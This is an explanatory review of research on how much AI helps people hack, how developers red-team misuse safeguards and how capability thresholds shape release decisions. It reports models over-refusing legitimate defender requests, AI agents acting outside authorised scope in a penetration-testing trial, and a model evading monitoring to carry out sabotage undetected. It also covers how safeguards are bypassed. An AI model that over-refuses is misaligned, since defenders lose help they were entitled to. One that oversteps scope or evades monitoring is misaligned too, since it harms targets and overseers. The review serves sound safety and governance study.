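Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can't show by itself how much AI helps, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition on the training platform Hack The Box, in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose which group to enter, and people who connect an agent to a hacking competition may be keener than the average entrant, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. A randomised controlled trial assigns AI access by chance, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck.

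In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, an early study at Meta, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave 62 employees an hour on one hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with the model Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but chance could easily explain either difference. Everyone worked without AI first, so the novices might have improved through practice. Some people also ran late for meetings during the second hour, which could have hidden a real benefit.

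Published trials were still rare a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI developers with a trial, and that one, from Anthropic, was about bioweapons. One reason is that testers have to recruit new people for each new trial, whereas they can rerun a benchmark on each new model. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on benchmark scores, so they didn't need to recruit people for a trial, but they relied on judgement instead of measurement.

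### RAND's trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people below expert level with hacking. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

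On the easiest of three complete attack chains, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and RAND found only limited evidence that novices benefited more.

Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, without making them much better at the later questions. If that is right, chatbots of this generation might have increased the number of people attempting attacks more than the number succeeding.

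Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make AI look less useful than it was.

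Half of the participants with AI also ran into refusals from the models' safeguards, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the models' ability and their safeguards together. That is appropriate for estimating what a novice with an ordinary account could do, but it probably underestimates how much a model without safeguards would help.

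### What a non-significant result can rule out

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least that large. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, especially in a small trial.

Suppose 15 of 39 novices with AI and 8 of 39 without it completed the easiest chain. These counts are invented, but they give the same 18-point gain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from −2 to +38 points. AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the novices' success rate. If the true gain were 18 points, a trial of this size would have about a 43% chance of producing a statistically significant result. RAND would need about 97 novices in each group to raise that chance to the customary 80%.

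The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If every group had 39 people, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points, so the trial alone can't show that AI helps novices more.

The results on the harder chains are more conclusive, although the uplift there was also not significant. If none of 39 novices with AI completed a chain, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their true success rate would be about 7%. Chatbots had clearly not made those attacks feasible for most novices in the time available. But a success rate of a few per cent could matter if thousands of people tried, and counting only completed chains leaves out any help AI gave people before they got stuck.

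Recruiting more participants would not remove other limits. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. They pointed out that researchers can't recruit the attackers they are worried about, and instead use students or professionals with different motives. People in the group without AI may also secretly use it, which makes the measured uplift too small. And finding no uplift on one route of attack doesn't rule it out on others.

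### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, whereas participants in the trial had almost never completed the harder challenges, even with eight hours. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only minimally, to get past hung processes.

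Both results can be true because they measure different things. The trial measured people who used AI as a chatbot. A novice using a chatbot has to describe the problem, carry out the advice, notice failures and report them accurately. An agent does most of this itself, so the novice's mistakes matter much less.

A live university hacking competition provides some direct evidence that users can limit what a model achieves. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, recorded how 41 participants used an AI assistant over 24 hours. Vague requests and missing context were often a bigger obstacle than the model's reasoning. Beginners tended to repeat a question in the hope of a better answer, while experts added technical detail. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges, testing twelve combinations of agent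 software and model. The best combination cost about $96 to run and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. A typical combination would have done worse. The competition had no randomised group without AI, so its results don't show how much the assistant helped overall.

RAND's follow-up can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of better models, because it changed both at once. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

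The follow-up also had no randomised human group. Its title refers to novices, but researchers operated the agent, and they may have been better than a novice at recognising a hung process or knowing when the job was done. RAND's conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks is plausible, but an inference. There is little direct evidence. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes only one researcher, with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience, who solved four of five competition challenges with an agent.

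In at least one of RAND's runs, a model found and used the progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a warning that attackers' agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. This run's time and cost therefore underestimate what an untouched target would take. The targets were also passive, and RAND recommends adding active defenders.

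### How quickly an assumed attacker goes out of date

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month after the trial ended and more than three months before RAND published the results. By then, a novice with a 2025 chatbot was no longer a good stand-in for a low-skilled attacker. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks models could complete would have nearly quadrupled between the start of the trial and the publication of its results.

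The AI can change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study had begun refusing far more requests after an update, although its name had stayed the same. If the developer doesn't keep the old version available, participants who start after an update use a different version of the model from those who finished before it.

People also change as they get more practice with AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it will help attackers over the next few years, but a trial measures only how well its participants use it now. Researchers can't remove this problem, but they can run the latest agents on a trial's challenges just before publication to find out whether the human results are already obsolete. RAND's follow-up cost so little that this check would be cheap.

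### A trial of people working with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the comparison that RAND's follow-up lacked. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to find and demonstrate weaknesses in a simulated network, and experts graded the findings by severity. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused authorised work. They also ran the agent once without a person.

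| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got results on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the authorised scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 0.04% of the time. This trial was much smaller than RAND's, but the effect was easier to detect because it was large, the two people in each pair had similar experience, and the scores gave credit for partial progress.

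Yu and colleagues think that people and agents together got further into the network than either could alone. The comparison with unaided people supports this well, but the comparison with the unaided agent is weak because it rests on a single run. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting in as the people who used it, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. People were doing something useful, according to the records, since they intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next.

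Participants who used AI were less good at keeping it within the agreed scope. They took 505 actions against systems outside that scope, compared with 8 in the group without AI. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but overstepping was also much more common among the other AI users than in the group without AI. Legitimate testers therefore can't assume that having a person in charge will keep an agent to its task.

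### Do beginners and defenders gain more?

Several studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts. In the Hack The Box competition, AI-assisted teams had a 3.2-fold advantage in solve rates among all teams, but only a 1.69-fold advantage among the top 5%, though self-selection could also affect this pattern. RAND's estimates also suggest that AI narrows the gap.

The best evidence comes from reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use it to analyse malicious software, and attackers use it to look for flaws. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each and randomly chose which one they would analyse with AI. Novices understood about 98% more per minute with AI, which brought them level with experts. Experts gained little. But three participants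 reported a nonexistent flaw after the model suggested it, and each spent more than three times the average time on the function in question.

AI seems to help with other defensive work. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study with 58 participants, found that people working with AI raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer network intrusions.

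There is less evidence about repairing flaws. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a trial of whether AI leads programmers to submit "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight PhD students, those working without AI submitted two fake fixes and those with AI submitted none. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the pilot was far too small to settle the question. They calculate that they need 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. The pilot also used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the model's age limits the result, as it does in RAND's trial.

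These gains for defenders can't simply be subtracted from the gains for attackers, because the studies measure different things, such as understanding per minute and completed attack chains. None of them tests AI-assisted attackers against AI-assisted defenders on the same network.

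## How are the safeguards against misuse tested?

A tester posing as a malicious user can get very different results from the same model, depending on which safeguards the developer has switched on.

### Four layers of protection

Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and add automatic filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter in which a fast program picks out anything related to hacking, then a slower model checks whether the answer breaks the rules and can block it. Another filter monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if something harmful seems to be coming.

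Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. If an account looks risky, OpenAI may review it, make the model refuse more types of requests from it, or ban it. Vetted access gives security professionals who have proved their identity some help that the filters block for everyone else.

A test of one layer can be a poor guide to the whole system. When Anthropic added its first generation of filters to a model, the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. Testers who had examined only the model's trained refusals would have greatly underestimated how well the full system was protected.

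Testers also have to attack the layers together to measure the strength of the whole system, because the same requests may get past more than one layer. Suppose the trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and the filters miss 10%. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of 1%, but that is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same requests get past both layers, the system could miss as many as 10%.

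### Fixed lists and testers who adapt

The simplest test is a fixed list of hostile requests, which takes little work to run and can be repeated on every new model. On OpenAI's list of cyber requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88–94%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (54–64%), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The test covered only the models' trained refusals, without the filters and other safeguards that protect the public versions.

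The comparison favours Astra, however. The AI attackers that wrote the requests had instructions to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to handle the requests badly. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. Astra had also been trained on attacks of this general kind, and a model can learn to recognise familiar attacks without becoming much better at resisting new ones.

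To check for this, OpenAI drew half of the test requests from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Astra's published refusal rate of 91.5% combines the two halves. Even if Astra refused every request in the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of the requests from the unfamiliar attacker. That is a good result, though the combined figures don't show how Sol did on those requests.

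An adaptive tester bases each new request on the model's previous answer, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI also ran AI attackers that did this over several messages, and found that Astra resisted them better than earlier models had. This result is more convincing than the 91.5%, because these attackers could adapt and were quite different from the ones used in training.

### Scoring by attempt budget

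An attacker needs only one success, so OpenAI scores adaptive tests by attempt budget, the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model passes at a given budget only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. At a budget of 50, it fails even if only the last attempt succeeds.

A score for single attempts doesn't show how quickly the pass rate will fall as an attacker makes more attempts. Suppose two models both refuse 90% of single attempts. The first has an independent 10% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request. The second always complies with a particular 10% of requests and always refuses the rest. If an attacker tries each request ten times, the first model refuses every attempt for only about 35% of requests (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), while the second still does so for 90%. So nobody can calculate from the 91.5% how long Astra would withstand a persistent attacker.

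Testing the model alone also lets a tester fail a thousand times without consequences, even though a real user might lose their account after twenty failures.

### Attacking the whole system

OpenAI also tested Astra with its other safeguards in place. It retried attacks that had worked on earlier models, varied them systematically and searched automatically for new ones. The old attacks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. The automated search found new ways to get help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. The search had an advantage over real attackers because it could use the model's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. One part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, counting only the model under test.

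Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the system and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria. A bypass counts only if it unlocks forbidden help and leaves the model able to do the work, since a model may cooperate but do the work badly. OpenAI's own search had found weaknesses, so the companies' lack of success is only weak evidence that none remain.

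Some bypasses matter much more than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability unique to its most capable models. Anthropic has an interest in describing its failure as minor, but others can check the comparison because many of the models it used are publicly available.

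Anthropic has since worked with other companies to draft a five-level scale for the severity of bypasses. The rating depends on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can find it. A bypass can therefore become less serious as other tools improve. For example, a bypass that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. The same bypass would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

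### Scale's comparison of six models

Developers write their own lists of hostile requests, so their figures are hard to compare. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that their company, Scale AI, sent the same 1,849 requests to six models in September 2026. People wrote the requests, and each was a single message. An AI judge recorded a violation if the model's answer was useful for an attack and specific enough to act on.

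The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model refused, because vague answers don't count as violations either.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it benefits if they think they need it. Its customers also include developers of leading models, which did best as a group. The comparison falls short of Scale's own advice to test models as coding agents and have security experts judge the results. The gap between 44% and 1% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the test is weak evidence about how well any of the models would resist an adaptive attacker.

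Scale's scoring method is useful regardless of the comparison. Graders first rate how harmful the request is, before they read the answer, because a harmless answer can make a suspicious request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the answer brings the user to doing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working tool brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to choose a target instead of writing the code. The two ratings together determine how serious a failure is. Scale counts providing a working scanner as a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical failure if the user named a victim.

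### When a refusal is the mistake

Most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, developers or students, and they often need the same information as attackers. A hospital engineer checking the booking site for a serious flaw may ask exactly what an intruder would ask. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. On OpenAI's fixed list, the small model GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of cyber requests, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

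The table shows the trade-off with invented figures. Its rows follow the four categories Anthropic uses for its filters, from benign to prohibited. The filter can't distinguish defenders from attackers, so it blocks the same share of requests from both.

| Request | Number from defenders | Number from attackers | Lenient filter refuses | Strict filter refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw in some code | 8,000 | 10 | 0% | 10% |
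| Look for common weaknesses in a system | 1,800 | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| Build an exploit for a flaw | 200 | 40 | 80% | 95% |
| Write ransomware | 0 | 20 | 95% | 100% |

The lenient filter wrongly refuses 340 requests from defenders and lets through 46 from attackers. The strict filter wrongly refuses 1,890 from defenders and lets through 26 from attackers, so it stops 20 more of the attackers' requests but wrongly refuses 1,550 more of the defenders'. Thirteen of those 20 requests are for routine help that attackers could probably get elsewhere. A developer that applied the strict settings only to exploits and ransomware would stop the other seven while wrongly refusing only 30 more requests than the lenient filter does.

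Real filters can't separate the categories so neatly. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the Amazon report, it trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more ordinary coding and debugging. Later in the year, Anthropic's chief executive still wrote that its filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

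In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured wrong refusals using 2,390 real requests from students defending networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too general to be useful as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. The models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers can make them too. These rates are out of date, but the difficulty remains because defenders still have to use words associated with attacks.

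One response is to judge what a request would accomplish and ignore the reason the user gives. Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, found in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) that three leading models refused one request but accepted another that asked for the same actions with a different introduction. They propose rating how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it takes. A developer would weigh these ratings against how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. The ratings still rely on experts' judgement, and each developer has to decide how much risk to accept.

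Developers can reduce the trade-off by giving vetted defenders separate access. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for exploits of the kind defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted users. In the invented example, the strict filter would do defenders little harm in the exploit row if most of the 200 requests came from people with this access. But an attacker who takes over a vetted account gets the same help, and a test of refusals or filters doesn't measure how well the developer protects these accounts.

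### Slow misuse and downloadable models

An attacker can spread an attack over weeks of requests that are each acceptable on their own. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs, which judges one request at a time, can miss such an attack even if the developer knows that all the requests came from the same person. Scale's graders look at whole conversations for this reason, but the 1,849 requests in its comparison were single messages.

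Account monitoring is the layer most likely to catch a patient attacker, but it is harder to test. Testers would have to run accounts that looked ordinary for weeks among the traffic of real users. OpenAI describes how it reviews suspicious accounts but doesn't say how many attackers the reviews catch. OpenAI may not know which person made a request, because businesses that build its models into their products can choose whether to send an identifier for each user. If an attacker divides the work between several companies' models, none of the companies sees all of it.

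Trained refusals are the only safeguard certain to come with a downloadable model. An attacker who runs it privately has no reason to add filters, and the developer can't monitor or ban anyone. Since users can often remove the refusals too, Scale's 44% may understate the risk from the model it tested. Campbell and colleagues point out that defenders usually have to use the models their organisations allow, so wrong refusals hinder them more than they hinder attackers. Testing a downloadable model with a fixed list of hostile requests shows only how it responds when unmodified. Retraining the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is more informative.

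## How do the findings affect whether a model is released?

A developer sets a capability threshold by describing an ability a model might gain and promising stronger protections if tests show that the model has it. For example, a policy might require account monitoring for any model that can break into a typical hospital network. If a test shows that a model can do this, the developer can still release it, but must add the monitoring and then decide whether the monitoring is good enough.

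A limit on the computing used in training would be easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while nobody can reliably estimate expected harm, which is what people worry about. Capability thresholds have become the most common compromise, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a February report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members' thresholds for hacking mostly concern two abilities: giving people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. The Forum advises developers to base the decision on several tests, because one result will rarely settle it, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

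### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for hacking. A model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened, important real systems and build working exploits of every severity for them. It is also Critical if, given a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry out the attack from start to finish. A Critical model needs stronger protections during development as well as before release, because it could do harm while still inside the company.

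### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Without waiting for firmer evidence, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, tightened protection of the model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run a copy), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

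The threshold didn't cause all of the delay. OpenAI also paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, though Astra wasn't involved in the attack. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. The published account isn't detailed enough to work out how much sooner Astra would have been released without the Critical level.

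On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The system card, published two days later, describes how much help Astra had attacking a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI allowed the experts to supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. It took 29 hours to break through the first version of the browser and less than 12 to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. These details make the tests much stronger evidence that Astra can work without human help, which the first condition requires. The card doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

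OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had deployed broadly. OpenAI restricted the model's advanced hacking functions, giving them first to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. That access is also limited. In one test, Astra with Daybreak Blue access fully completed only 3.5% of advanced cyber requests.

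The designation therefore changed who could use Astra's abilities, while the release depended on a second judgement, about the safeguards. OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, sabotage of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary omits details that might help attackers. It includes many test results but no estimate of the remaining risk.

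One of those results was worse than the previous model's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Monitoring is one of the safeguards against a model that attacks something without permission. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, but pointed out that Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its other tests. Someone who put more weight on the monitoring result could have accepted every fact in the system card and still opposed the release.

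### How much rests on the word "hardened"

Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This matters for the Critical designation because both of OpenAI's conditions for it require hardened targets.

The two companies had attacked different targets. Irregular ran its browser challenge with the sandbox switched off. OpenAI's experts first gave Astra a browser build that lacked some of the public version's protections. They discovered this only after Astra had broken through, then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. So even specialists who choose their own target can misjudge how hardened it is. The system card also uses "hardened" for the ExploitBench benchmark's browser engine, which runs without the rest of the browser.

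OpenAI has two clear successes against hardened targets if the term means the current official version of a carefully protected product, but neither company reported a success against a bank's network with extra protections and a security team on duty. The boundary between OpenAI's own levels is also unclear, because a model is rated High if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical if it can devise and execute new attacks against "hardened" ones.

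"Many" is also vague. The expert-led tests produced successes against one browser and one operating system, though other results suggest that the ability is broader. In a new internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software resembling components of OpenAI's systems, nearly all through previously unknown flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. But OpenAI doesn't rely on those components for security and surrounds them with stronger barriers, so the result is better evidence that the ability is broad than that it works against hardened targets.

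OpenAI's decision was still sensible. If it interpreted "hardened" too loosely, the result was some extra protection and delay, whereas too strict an interpretation could have led it to release a Critical model with the safeguards for a High one. But a developer in more of a hurry could choose the strict interpretation, and the wording wouldn't prove it wrong.

### What other developers promise

Other companies' thresholds contain similar gaps. The table paraphrases four from the Frontier Model Forum's list, which was accurate as of January 2026.

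| Developer | What the model would have to do | Wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or attack hardened targets with new strategies, unaided | "Hardened", "many" |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Sufficient" help, "severe" |
| Meta (first of three) | Take over a well-protected company network from start to finish, automatically | "Best practice" protection |
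| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "Material" help |

The Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what "significant" help means and have little agreement on best practice in security. It also found that most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and contain little about how a model might help a state's hackers, who could cause the most harm.

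Some developers had no cyber threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) reported that xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, adds an earlier warning, an "alert threshold" for models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can then examine such a model more closely and prepare. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas.

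If a model does reach the critical level, Google may still release it once the remaining risk is acceptable. Google judges this partly by what competitors have already released. If other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may well be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

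Anthropic changed its own policy because of a related worry, that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list alone. The Forum's list included a cyber threshold for Anthropic, which covered greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. The July 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for hacking. Jackson and colleagues note that a separate compliance document from Anthropic does sort AI-enabled cyberattacks into tiers of risk.

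A developer can hold back a model even if its policy sets no cyber threshold. For example, if Anthropic thought its filters against misuse were too weak for a new model, it could delay the release until they improved. The same kind of judgement about safeguards decided Astra's release, and it might protect the public better than a loosely defined threshold. But Anthropic's policy would give outsiders no stated level of hacking ability for judging when the delay should end.

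### Turning a test score into an estimate of harm

Capability thresholds don't measure how much harm a model would do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* contrasts them with US aviation rules, which require failures likely to bring down an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An engineer can compare a design with that number, but nobody can calculate from OpenAI's definition of Critical how much damage Astra's safeguards prevent.

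Murray and colleagues tried to supply such numbers for their nine attack scenarios. They start with a baseline, the value each of four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) would have without useful AI. The baseline figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

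Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small clinics. Each attempt has two steps, breaking in and then locking the patient records. A new model has just solved a difficult benchmark task.

| | Without AI | With the model | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumed unchanged |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% | Expert judgement |
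| Chance of then locking the records | 25% | 50% | Expert judgement |
| Chance that both steps succeed | 5% | 15% | Multiplication |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 150 | Multiplication |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 | Assumed unchanged |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $30 million | Multiplication |

The second step's probability applies only to attackers who have completed the first, so the two probabilities can be multiplied (0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15).

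A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached, extends this calculation to uncertain inputs. Here, arrows run from the benchmark result to both steps. Suppose the testers are only 70% sure that the model can solve the task reliably, and that it would otherwise be no help. The overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%, which means $24 million of damage a year. Averaging each step separately and multiplying the averages would give 27% × 42.5%, or about 11.5%. That is slightly too low because it ignores that a model good enough to help with one step will probably help with the other.

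The testing contributes very little to this estimate. It shows whether the model solved the task, but no data connect solving that task with a rise from 25% to 50% in the second step. Given the same test result showing that the model can solve the task, an expert who expected a rise to only 30% would put the yearly damage at $18 million, while one who expected a rise to 70% would put it at $42 million.

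Murray and colleagues tried to make these judgements more systematic. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A computer drew many samples from the resulting ranges to estimate the spread of possible damage. For one scenario, each expert had to make 50 such estimates, and only nine of the 43 people invited agreed to take part. Their answers varied most on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

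A release decision also depends on the model's safeguards, which the scenarios leave out. In the example, if the safeguards kept nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, 900 attempts would succeed 5% of the time and 100 would succeed 15% of the time. The damage would be $12 million a year instead of $30 million. Knowing that difference would help someone decide whether to release the model, but the nine-in-ten figure would be another judgement, since tests of safeguards don't measure how many real attackers give up.

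Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks because the networks can combine different kinds of evidence, show uncertainty openly and be updated as new evidence arrives. The last advantage is mostly theoretical for now, because there is little data on harm traceable to AI. Google DeepMind had the same problem when it estimated harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. It called the estimates highly uncertain but used them as a rough guide to which scenarios to prioritise.

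The cyber estimates are much too uncertain to decide whether a particular model should be released. They can reasonably be used to show which assumption matters most. They also give specific predictions, such as that damage will triple, which are much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" help.

### Who should judge the result?

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they make a developer act before anyone is hurt. OpenAI tightened its security in August because it could not rule out an ability it had described years earlier, when it had little commercial reason to look for risks. A written definition also gives critics something specific to dispute, and without one nobody could have compared Irregular's result with OpenAI's claim.

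OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests that mattered most, interpreted the results and approved its own safeguards. Outsiders tested parts of the system, but the full evidence became public only on the day of release, too late for objections to affect the launch. An analysis of Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Developers can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026).

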